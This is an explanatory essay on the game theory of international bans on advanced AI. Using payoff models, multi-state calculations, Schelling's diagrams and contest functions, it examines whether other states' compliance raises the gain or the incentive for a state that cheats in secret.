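# Why widespread compliance with an AI ban raises the payoff to a covert defector

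## What does the argument claim, and about what kind of ban?

A ban on advanced AI is an international agreement to stop developing artificial intelligence above a set level. A pause is a ban with an end date. People who propose such agreements mostly fear artificial superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, and doubt that anyone could control it with present methods. Like any treaty between rivals, a ban could fail because a party signs it and then cheats. Some critics think this problem is worse for AI than for most things states have agreed to give up, because the more faithfully the others comply, the more a party that cheats secretly stands to gain.

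Suppose ten states could build advanced AI. While all ten are trying, each has nine rivals, and a lead does not last long because the others buy similar chips, hire similar people and copy what works. Then all ten sign a ban. Nine of them stop, and the tenth carries on in secret. Even if it does exactly the same work as before, each month now adds to its lead, and the other nine are no longer building AI that could counter it. If they find out too late, the lead may already be decisive, meaning large enough for the tenth state to impose its will before the others can catch up or respond.

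Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give rough figures for how long leads in AI last in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. That is sensible if the halt is to work, but it would also leave a successful cheat without competitors.

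The argument makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that compliance by others raises what a covert defector, a party that has joined the ban and secretly develops prohibited AI, can gain. The second is that the verifier, the state or international body that runs the system for checking compliance, is the party best placed to collect those gains. A person could accept the first claim and still think the verifier is the party least able to get away with cheating, perhaps because everybody watches it. The second claim also requires a verifier with the means to build AI, which a small secretariat with no chips or AI researchers would lack.

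### An early version

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, made part of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he argued that no one could prevent it. All advances in automation bring such an economic, military and even artistic advantage, he wrote, that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

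Vinge comes close to the claim about payoffs, but he does not say that the advantage grows as more parties abstain, which is the step that makes widespread compliance itself a source of temptation. In his account the advantage exists already, and a prohibition only determines who gets it. He is also more confident than the argument requires. "Assures" means that somebody will certainly go ahead, whereas the claim about payoffs is only that whoever does so, and succeeds, will win more. And he was writing about laws and customs in general, without the inspectors, chip counts and agreed responses to violations that make up most of the recent proposals.

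### What the proposals would forbid, and who would check

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires owners of large groups of AI chips, meaning those with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025), to keep them in monitored facilities. It also restricts research into better training methods, since a better method could produce a more capable model from a run that stays under the limit. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until the agreement's members judged that development was safe, potentially for decades.

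Under this draft, the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body coordinates verification, but both governments also check compliance with their own intelligence services, because neither would otherwise trust that the other had no secret project. The two states most able to build the prohibited AI would therefore be among the main verifiers.

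MIRI's staff are also connected with a different design, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the parties elect. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, and two thirds could grant an exemption, which would permit a chosen activity that the ban denies to everyone else. The thresholds are much the same as in the November draft, but this verifier is a committee whose members would have to deceive one another to cheat.

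Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, would let development continue for longer. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. This is a pause in the strict sense. Both countries would spend those five years with AI as good as their best scientists, so a party that cheated would start from that level.

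The "hardwired pause" puts the restriction into the chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in October 2026, and two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus, a science magazine. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would find and register existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. Enforcement depends on the supply chain. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print these chips, and one German company makes the mirrors inside them, so a handful of governments could control what gets built.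 Fithian expects cheating on a useful scale to be very difficult, though he said the verification tools are still in development.

A covert defector would hide something different in each case. Under the MIRI draft, it might be an undeclared cluster or a group of researchers working on forbidden methods. Under Plan A, it would be training outside the audited clusters. Under the hardwired pause, it would be a stock of unregistered old chips or a secret factory for new ones, though such factories are hard to build even openly.

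### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No such ban is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. A year later, Nautilus wrote that the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

The two governments have a dialogue. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start it, two years after the last official round (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct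 channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump announced afterwards that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist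 regulation" of the technology. The two presidents were due to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The White House has an accord with six companies in the United States. *EUA* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026) reports that by December the companies had promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments caps a training run. A state can build what it likes under an alert channel, an exchange of testing methods and a company audit, so it doesn't need to cheat on them to get ahead. The argument about covert defection is about an agreement that might exist later.

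### The argument as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful here because "the defector gains" can mean more than one thing. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a party, counting everything the party cares about, including security, wealth, influence and the danger of the AI itself. If two parties, A and B, can each comply with the ban or defect from it, there are four possible outcomes, which four letters can describe.

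| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets C, B gets C | A gets S, B gets T |
| **A defects** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets R, B gets R |

C is a party's payoff if both comply, T if it alone defects and the other does not respond, R if both race, and S if it complies while the other defects. The letters in this table differ from those in most textbooks, which use R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. In the example of the ten states, A is the tenth state and B is the other nine treated as a single actor, which is a large simplification.

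By definition, A gets T only if B does not answer the defection. If B discovers A's programme early and restarts its own, the two are soon racing, and A gets something closer to R, perhaps with a head start. An open defector would nearly always meet that response, so the argument concerns secret ones.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Which combinations are equilibria depends on how the four payoffs rank. In a prisoner's dilemma, the order from best to worst is T, C, R, S. A does better by defecting whether B complies (T is higher than C) or defects (R is higher than S). The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both receive R although each would have preferred C.

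In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, C is higher than T, so each party would rather comply as long as the other does. It defects only if it expects the other to defect, because R is still higher than S. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both comply and a worse one in which both race. Two governments could end up racing without either wanting to cheat, because neither believed the other would comply.

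The claim is that a defector gets a higher payoff when its rival complies (T) than when its rival is racing (R). That can be true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. But a government deciding whether to break a ban that others are keeping needs to compare T with C.

Analyses of AI agreements start from different games. In Gan's model, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries gain from mutual restraint, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, so T is higher than C unless monitoring changes the payoffs. For the hardwired pause, Holliday told Nautilus that he and his co-authors study only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can be confident the other is pausing too. That closely matches the definition of a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, verification only has to show each side that the other has stopped, because neither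 then has a reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that knew for certain that its rival had stopped would still prefer to defect. Inspectors therefore have to make a secret programme so likely to be discovered, and early enough for the others to respond, that defecting is no longer the better choice.

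## Does a rival's compliance raise the incentive to defect, or only the payoff?

When a rival complies with a ban, a government would get more from defecting, because the rival is not competing for the lead. It would also get more from complying, because the rival is not a threat. The net incentive to defect is the payoff from defecting minus the payoff from complying, which is T minus C if the rival complies and R minus S if it races. The rival's compliance therefore raises this incentive only if it adds more to the payoff from defecting than to the payoff from complying.

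### Gan's four payoffs

Gan builds the payoffs in his model from survival, control, cost and the risk of catastrophe. For each country, survival is worth 1 and full control over what follows is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both develop the AI, each gets half the control, worth 2. If only one develops it, that country gets all the control and the other gets none. Developing the AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither country develops the AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the value of survival and control, but the costs are still subtracted.

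Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times what the country would then have, minus its costs:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them. He writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. He also chose the game's catastrophe probabilities, which are separate from those his simulation of AI progress produces. The numbers can show how the parts of the argument fit together, but not whether any real government would cheat.

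If country B is racing, country A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by complying, so its net incentive to advance is 0.4. If B complies instead, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by complying, so its net incentive is 0.7. B's compliance more than triples A's payoff from advancing, which is the increase the argument about covert defectors relies on. But it also more than quadruples A's payoff from complying, so A's net incentive to advance rises by only 0.3.

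Splitting A's net incentive into its parts shows why the rise is so small.

| What A gains or loses by advancing | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Control, allowing for the risk of catastrophe | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Survival, apart from control | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Extra cost of development | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Net incentive to defect** | **0.7** | **0.4** |

If B complies, A already has half the control and can take B's half by advancing. If B races, A has no control unless it races too, which gives it half. Either way, advancing gains A half the control. That half is worth a little more when B complies, because a catastrophe is then less likely to destroy it.

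With equal shares of control, B's compliance raises A's net incentive to defect only if the second country to advance would add more risk of catastrophe than the first. In Gan's example, the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 20. Each country has 3 at stake, so the extra 10 points account for the whole 0.3 difference in A's net incentive.

Unequal shares of control change the result differently for each country. In one variant, Gan gives the stronger country 60% of control both in a race and when both countries comply. With those shares in his formulas, the weaker country's compliance lowers the stronger country's net incentive to defect from 0.64 to 0.34, while the stronger country's compliance raises the weaker country's from 0.16 to 1.06. The weaker country has little to gain by racing a stronger rival, but a great deal to gain by advancing while that rival complies. In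 this example, the argument that a rival's compliance raises the incentive to defect holds only for the weaker country.

### When losing is worse

Gan's value for S assumes that a country which waits while its rival takes control survives as well as anyone else and loses only its say in what follows. Many people who worry about an AI race expect much worse. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this outcome "fatal for the loser" and argues that each government would launch an AI it knew to be unsafe to stop the other from taking control first.

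Suppose S is 0.1 and the other three payoffs stay the same. A's net incentive to defect is then 0.9 against a racing rival (1.0 minus 0.1) and still 0.7 against a complying one. B's compliance now reduces A's incentive to defect. It raises A's payoff from advancing from 1.0 to 3.2, but it raises the payoff from complying by more, from 0.1 to 2.5. The two incentives are equal when S is 0.3.

If losing is so bad, racing is worse too, since a country can race and lose, but this doesn't reverse the result here. Suppose each country's half share in a race is an even chance of winning everything, and the loser gets nothing, not even survival. R falls to 0.7 and S falls further, to −0.2, so the net incentive against a racing rival is again 0.9.

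The general test is that a rival's compliance raises the net incentive to defect only if

T − C > R − S.

For two identical parties, adding C and S to both sides of the condition gives T + S > C + R. The left side is their combined payoff when one defects alone, and the right side is the midpoint between their combined payoffs under the ban (2C) and in a race (2R). So compliance raises the incentive to defect if the combined payoff with a lone defector is closer to that under the ban than to that in a race. In Gan's example, the combined payoffs are 5.0 under the ban, 3.8 with a lone defector and 2.0 in a race, and 3.8 is above the midpoint of 3.5. Lowering S to 0.1 reduces the lone-defector total to 3.3, which is below the midpoint.

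The test needs more information than a ranking of the four outcomes. The ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma whether S is 0.6 or 0.1. Showing that a ban would be a prisoner's dilemma therefore shows that each party is tempted to cheat, but not that the others' compliance adds to the temptation.

### Why the size of the incentive matters

In both versions A does better by defecting whatever B does, so the size of its margin, whether 0.4 or 0.9, affects its choice only if something else makes advancing less attractive. Suppose that chips become scarce, which lowers each country's payoff from building advanced AI by 0.5, whether or not its rival is building too. With Gan's original payoffs, A would still gain 0.2 by advancing against a rival that complies, but it would lose 0.1 by advancing against one that races. Each country would then want to build only if the other did not, a situation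 game theorists call a game of chicken. Neither country wants a race, but a ban that both keep is unstable because the first to break it gains.

If S = 0.1 and the extra cost is 0.8, A would lose 0.1 by advancing against a rival that complies and gain 0.1 by advancing against one that races, so the game becomes a trust dilemma. Making AI more expensive helps in both cases, but the remaining problem is opportunism in the game of chicken and mistrust in the trust dilemma.

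Economists describe this difference with the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements. When a rival becomes more aggressive, by charging less or producing more, a firm does best to hold back if their products are strategic substitutes, and to become more aggressive as well if they are strategic complements. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied firms whose actions in one market change their costs in a second, and so change how their competitors behave there. They found that whether a firm gains from being more aggressive in the first market depends partly on whether the competitors' products are strategic substitutes or complements.

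AI programmes are strategic substitutes if T minus C exceeds R minus S, and strategic complements if R minus S is larger. The argument about covert defectors depends on their being substitutes. In the usual picture of an AI race, each side builds because the other is building, which makes the programmes complements. A country that stops first strengthens its rival's incentive to build if programmes are substitutes, but weakens it if they are complements. Some disagreements about whether a country should stop first may come from different estimates of S.

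### Greed and fear

Researchers who run prisoner's dilemma experiments separate the reasons for defecting in much the same way. They call T minus C "greed" and R minus S "fear", and divide each by T minus S to put games with different stakes on one scale. A rival's compliance raises the incentive to defect if greed is larger than fear. This is true with Gan's payoffs, where greed is 0.27 and fear is 0.15, but not with S at 0.1, where greed is 0.23 and fear is 0.29.

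The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the distinction to states in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. He also thought cooperation was easier when defence has the advantage over attack. A country that could defend itself against a rival's AI would have a higher S, and so less reason to defect out of fear. Its defences would not reduce its own greed, and they would reduce the rival's only if they were good enough to lower T, the amount the rival could win.

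In the 1960s, Rapoport and Chammah ran experiments that shaped much of the later research. They had people play the same game repeatedly, which makes it hard to tell whether people respond more to greed or to fear, since a player may cooperate in one round to keep the other cooperating in the next. They also required mutual cooperation to give the highest combined payoff, so 2C must exceed T + S, and many later experimenters adopted this condition. Gan's payoffs meet it whether S is 0.6 or 0.1, so the condition doesn't determine whether greed or fear is larger.

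In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) used four one-shot games. They set T and S each at a high or a low value and kept the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection fixed. Lowering S from 0.6 to 0.1, as above, is the same kind of change. Both greed and fear helped predict whether people cooperated, and greed had the larger effect. In the same year, Schmidt and colleagues varied the other two payoffs across six games and found effects of similar size. Players in both experiments learned the result of each game before starting the next, so some may have defected because an earlier partner had defected on them.

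Larger and more recent work has not settled whether temptation or the risk of being exploited better explains how often people cooperate. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that Mengel's 2018 meta-analysis of 73 games found risk to be the best explanation, with temptation explaining nothing further. But some of those games did not meet the usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. When Gächter and colleagues excluded them, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect once they accounted for efficiency, meaning how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection.

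Gächter and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 1,993 participants. In one of the two main studies, students and online workers each played eight games in which temptation, risk and efficiency varied independently, without learning the results between games. People cooperated less when temptation was higher, but risk made no detectable difference. In the other main study, each person played only one of the eight games, and neither temptation nor risk had a significant effect. Higher efficiency increased cooperation in both studies. This is odd if players care only about their own payoff, because no single player can choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

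Money payoffs also leave out part of what people want. *Experimental tests of the indirect evolutionary approach* describes a 1998 experiment by Ahn, Ostrom and Walker, who asked 136 people to rank the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma they had just played. Forty per cent preferred mutual cooperation to defecting on a partner who cooperated, so for them C was higher than T, even though defecting paid substantially more. Another 27% were indifferent.

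These results give the argument about covert defectors modest support at best. Greed sometimes affects what people do, but not reliably, and the behavior of strangers playing for small sums is a poor guide to how governments would act when they expect to win or lose control of the future. The experiments are more useful as a warning against inferring a government's payoffs from material gains alone.

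### How two RAND papers model the choice

Two papers from RAND, an American policy research organisation, treat the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work) as a game between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

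Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a rival's compliance could raise or lower the incentive to defect. Wonder weapons don't settle which. A weapon that only one side has makes winning alone better and being left behind worse, so it increases both greed (the gain from defecting when the rival complies) and fear (the loss avoided by defecting when the rival defects). Its effect on the comparison between them depends on which it increases more.

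The question has a clear answer under the payoffs in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a larger prize than the other. Each has an even chance of being first if they move at the same speed, and a country that accelerates alone has a better chance. If either accelerates, a shared penalty representing the risk of catastrophe lowers both payoffs.

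If the prizes are 10 and 2, a lone accelerator comes first three times in four, and the shared cost is 1, then a country's payoff is 6 if both countries keep to the baseline (C), 7 if it alone accelerates (T), 5 if both accelerate (R), and 3 if only its rival does (S). A country gains 2 by accelerating if its rival accelerates, but only 1 if its rival keeps to the baseline. The rival's restraint therefore raises the payoff from accelerating from 5 to 7 but halves the incentive to accelerate. With a shared cost of 3, a country would lose 1 by accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline, and the game would be a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

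In this model, a rival's restraint lowers the net incentive to accelerate by exactly the shared cost, whatever values are used. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival creates the danger, but if the rival is already accelerating, joining in adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues model the pace of development, and somebody always builds AGI in their game, so the baseline is not a ban. Restraint by one side would still lower the other's incentive if the baseline were a complete halt, provided both prefer the halt to a race, because in their model the combined payoff to a lone winner and the loser is no higher than that to two racers.

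In a second version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. These returns could reverse the result if accelerating were much more profitable against a cautious rival than against one that was also accelerating. A lone programme might earn such returns if it could sell its products openly, which would be harder for a secret one.

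Gan's model and the single-round RAND model differ mainly in how much danger the second programme adds. Abraham and colleagues list their assumption about this among those they would like to relax. If the second accelerator added expected harm of its own, a rival's restraint would raise the net incentive to defect whenever that harm was larger than the first accelerator's. Gan's formulas give the same condition for equal countries. Two programmes that each had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would not meet it, because the first adds 20 percentage points of risk and the second only 16. To meet it, the second programme would also have to make the first more dangerous, for instance because each side cuts corners to stay ahead. A lone defector expecting no rivals could take more care, which would make defecting alone more attractive than these fixed risks suggest.

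## What changes as more states comply?

In a two-party game, the rival either complies or races. If ten states can build advanced AI, a defector's chance of winning depends on how many of the other nine comply. Suppose each active programme is equally likely to finish first. If all ten states race, each has a 10% chance of winning. If nine comply and the tenth continues in secret, it is certain to win as long as it finishes.

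The chance of winning rises slowly at first. If five of the other nine states stop, the tenth has four rivals, and its chance has risen from 10% to only 20%. It reaches 50% when eight have stopped and 100% when the ninth does. More than half of the total increase comes from the last state to comply, so an incomplete ban creates much less of this temptation than a nearly universal one.

### A defector may not be alone

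A government that thinks it can cheat undetected should expect that others might be cheating too. Suppose each of the other nine states secretly defects with probability 10%, independently of the rest. To find the defector's chance of being first, suppose initially that it also defects with probability 10%. The probability that at least one of the ten defects is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and whenever at least one defects, exactly one wins. Because the ten states are alike, each has a tenth of that 65% chance of winning, or 6.5%. A state can win only if it defects, which it does 10% of the time, so its chance of winning when it defects is 6.5% divided by 10%, or 65%.

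For n states that each defect with probability p, the same reasoning gives

chance of being first = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

With ten states and p at 10%, the defector has a 39% chance of facing no rivals and a 39% chance of facing exactly one. Doubt about whether the other states are complying matters most when the ban is nearly complete, as the table shows.

| Other states in the ban | Other states racing openly | Chance of being first if all members comply | Chance if each member cheats with probability 10% |
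|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 18% |
| 7 | 2 | 33% | 28% |
| 8 | 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 9 | 0 | 100% | 65% |

The 65% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each state decides independently whether to cheat. States may cheat for a shared reason, such as a discovery that makes training cheap enough to hide. In the extreme case, where either all ten cheat or none does, a defector always has nine rivals, and its chance of being first falls back to 10%. A government that finds cheating attractive therefore has some reason to think that more rivals are cheating than the formula implies.

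The calculation also assumes that a secret programme finishes. If hiding slows the programme enough to cut its chance of finishing to 30%, even a defector with no rivals wins only 30% of the time. If that chance is below 10%, the defector would have been more likely to win an open race among all ten states.

### From chances to payoffs

Extending Gan's payoffs from two countries to ten equal states shows how the net incentive to defect changes as more of them comply. The extended model keeps his values, costs and risks of catastrophe, except that, for simplicity, the 40% risk applies whenever more than one programme is active. All ten states share control equally if they all comply. Otherwise, only the states with active programmes share it.

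| Other states complying | Payoff from complying | Payoff from defecting | Net incentive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.06 | 3.20 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.36 |

A lone defector gets 3.2, the same as in the two-country game. But its net incentive to defect is three times as large, 2.14 compared with 0.7, because a state that keeps the ban now has a tenth of the control rather than half. It therefore risks less of its own control by defecting and can take more from the other states.

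If many other states are racing, the incentive to race disappears. A tenth of the control is worth 0.24 after allowing for the 40% risk of catastrophe, which is less than the extra 0.6 a programme costs. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Without a ban, three or four states would race and the others would stay out, because a fifth programme would lose money.

In the two-country game, a rival's compliance lowered the incentive to defect when being left behind was nearly fatal. With ten equal states, compliance by the others still raises that incentive. If a complying state gets only 0.1 whenever anyone else is active, its net incentive to defect is 0.9 against a single racer and lower against several, compared with 2.14 when all the others comply. The claim that compliance strengthens the temptation to cheat is therefore more robust with many equal parties than with two.

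The incentive to defect weakens again when a state doubts that the others are complying. If each of the other nine states has a 10% chance of cheating, the average net incentive falls from 2.14 to about 1.02.

But real states are far from equal. A state that holds 40% of the control under the ban would gain about 1.1 by defecting alone, while one that holds 2.5% would gain about 2.4. On these numbers, the weakest states would gain the most from defecting, though they are also the least likely to have the chips and researchers to succeed.

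### Schelling's diagrams

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) plots choices of this kind as two curves. The horizontal axis shows how many others choose restraint. The first curve shows a person's payoff from joining them, and the second shows the payoff from staying out. The height of the second curve above the first is the incentive to stay out. The table above gives points on such a pair of curves.

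In Schelling's many-person prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs to joining and to staying out both rise as more people join, because everyone benefits when others hold back. The payoff to staying out is always higher, but the gap can widen or narrow. Whaling is his example of a widening gap. If the number of boats is fixed, the more the others restrict their catch, the more whales are left for a boat that ignores the limit. The gap narrows when members share the cost of a lighthouse, since each new member makes it cheaper for the next to join.

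In a ban on AI, the prize for a lone defector resembles the whales, and the cost of running inspections resembles the lighthouse. In the ten-state example, the gap between the curves grows, with nearly all of the growth at the far right, where the last rival stops.

Schelling also considers curves that cross. In one diagram, joining is better than staying out only if enough others have joined. This is the trust dilemma with many players, who can be stuck in the worse equilibrium until enough of them switch together to pass the crossing point. In a footnote he applies the diagram to weapons. Someone may want to be armed only if everybody else is, and he asks whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons. If the weapons are hidden, nobody knows how many others are armed, so nobody can tell which side of the crossing point they are on. Governments under an AI ban would be in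 that position if they could not verify each other's compliance.

In the ten-state example, the payoffs cross the other way, so staying in the ban is better when many others are racing, and defecting is better when most comply. Schelling's farmers face a similar incentive to defect when most of them spray insecticide. Spraying is pointless if no neighbour sprays and worthwhile once some do, but if nearly everybody sprays, there are too few insects left to justify the expense. The district can settle into a pattern where most farmers spray, a few don't, and the crops survive. An AI ban might settle at nearly full compliance in the same way, but even one defector would be enough to defeat its purpose if a single programme can gain a decisive lead.

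Alliances also change the incentive to defect. Schelling shows that when a large group divides into two equal coalitions, each deciding for all its members, the coalitions may or may not face a prisoner's dilemma. If the ten states formed two blocs, and each bloc valued survival and control as one of Gan's countries does, the net incentive to defect would fall from 2.14 back to 0.7, because a bloc that keeps the ban already has half the control. The incentive therefore depends on the number of parties that decide independently whether to build AI, which may be much smaller than the number that sign.

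### Would the smallest secret programme win?

So far every programme has been the same size. Economists use a contest success function to work out each party's chance of winning when they put in different amounts of effort. In the most common version, the ratio form, a party's chance is its own effort divided by everyone's:

chance of winning = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Ten equal efforts give each party a 10% chance of winning, as before. If nine parties put in nothing, the tenth wins with any effort above zero. Universal restraint therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because any party could turn an equal chance into certain victory with almost no effort. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connects contests of this kind with races to innovate, which makes the ratio form a natural first choice for AI.

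Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, since peace does sometimes occur. He proposed a difference form, in which the gap between the parties' efforts determines the result:

chance of winning = e^(kxᵢ) / (e^(kx₁) + e^(kx₂) + … + e^(kxₙ)).

The parameter k sets how much a given gap in effort affects each side's chance of winning. In one of his examples, two parties compete for a prize worth 100, k is 0.04 and each unit of effort reduces a party's payoff by 1. If neither makes an effort, each can expect 50. If one puts in 10 units while the other does nothing, its chance of winning rises to about 60%, but its expected payoff falls to 49.9 once the effort is subtracted. Defecting leaves a party worse off, so peace is an equilibrium.

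With ten parties and the same k, peace lasts until the prize is worth about 127. At that point, a defector breaks even only with an effort of about 80. An effort of 10 would raise its chance from 10% to just 14%. Only large-scale cheating is therefore worth attempting here, whereas a token programme would be worthwhile under the ratio form.

Which form suits a ban depends on what the parties are competing for. The ratio form fits a race to build superintelligence reasonably well, because a state with no programme cannot win, though the form also assumes that even a tiny programme will succeed. The difference form may be better for modelling control over what follows. Hirshleifer thought it applied where there are sanctuaries, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted, so that the losing side keeps something. States that complied with the ban would still have their armies and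 existing AI, and might keep some control even after another state built superintelligence first. If so, the lone defector's prize would be smaller than the examples above assume.

Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, shows that the difference and ratio forms are closely related. He starts with a contest in which the highest total of effort and luck wins. If luck follows a particular bell-like distribution, the difference form with k equal to 1 gives each party's chance of winning. Relabelling e^x as "effort" turns this into the ratio form, except that the lowest possible effort is one instead of zero, so the sudden jump disappears. A party that doubles the minimum while nine others stay at it wins with probability 2/11, or 18%. A defector's chance under a ban therefore depends on what the compliant states keep. If they have idle chips and researchers who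 could go back to work, a small secret programme is far from certain to win. A ban that dismantled this capacity would bring their effort closer to zero, and so bring a lone defector closer to the jump, where even a small programme is certain to win.

The ratio form can also be used to work out how much a defector would spend. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) models a contest in which each potential contestant takes part with an independent probability p, as in the 65% calculation, and those who take part choose how much to spend. As p rises, the amount each participant spends first increases and then falls, while total spending keeps increasing. With ten potential contestants, a participant would spend about 2% of the prize's value if p is 1%, 14% if p is 10%, and 9% if all ten are sure to take part. A defector who suspects a few hidden rivals therefore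 has reason to build a bigger programme than one who trusts the others to comply.

### Joining, and joining in order to cheat

Wider membership also affects whether states want to belong. Suppose a ban gives each member a benefit v, which increases with coverage, the share of the world's relevant AI capacity that the ban covers and inspectors can verify. Complying reduces a member's payoff by a. A member found guilty of cheating receives a penalty f. This happens with probability d if the member cheated and, through error, with probability e if it didn't. Cheating brings an extra gain g, but hiding it reduces the payoff by h. A state that stays outside gets zero.

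An honest member gets v − a − ef, and a secret cheat gets v + g − h − df. It is better to join and comply than to stay out if

v − a − ef > 0,

and better to comply than to cheat if

(d − e)f > g + a − h.

Greater coverage raises v, which makes the condition for joining easier to meet. Suppose v is 10 at full coverage and falls in proportion as coverage falls. If a is 2, f is 20 and e is 5%, a state gains by joining once coverage passes 30%. But v does not appear in the condition for complying, because a state that cheats undetected gets the same benefits as everyone else. If g also rises with coverage, as it does when each new member means one fewer rival, wider coverage can give states more reason to join the ban and also more reason to cheat on it.

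As more states join the ban, staying outside means giving up more, so secret cheating becomes more attractive relative to open refusal. A state determined to build advanced AI, even one already racing openly, might therefore join and cheat in secret.

Membership would discourage cheating more if cheats were also expelled. The total penalty would then be f + v, which would grow as more states joined. But each extra unit of benefit from membership would offset only d − e units of gain from cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest members, the benefits of membership must grow more than twice as fast as the gain from cheating to keep the temptation to cheat from increasing.

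### States outside the ban

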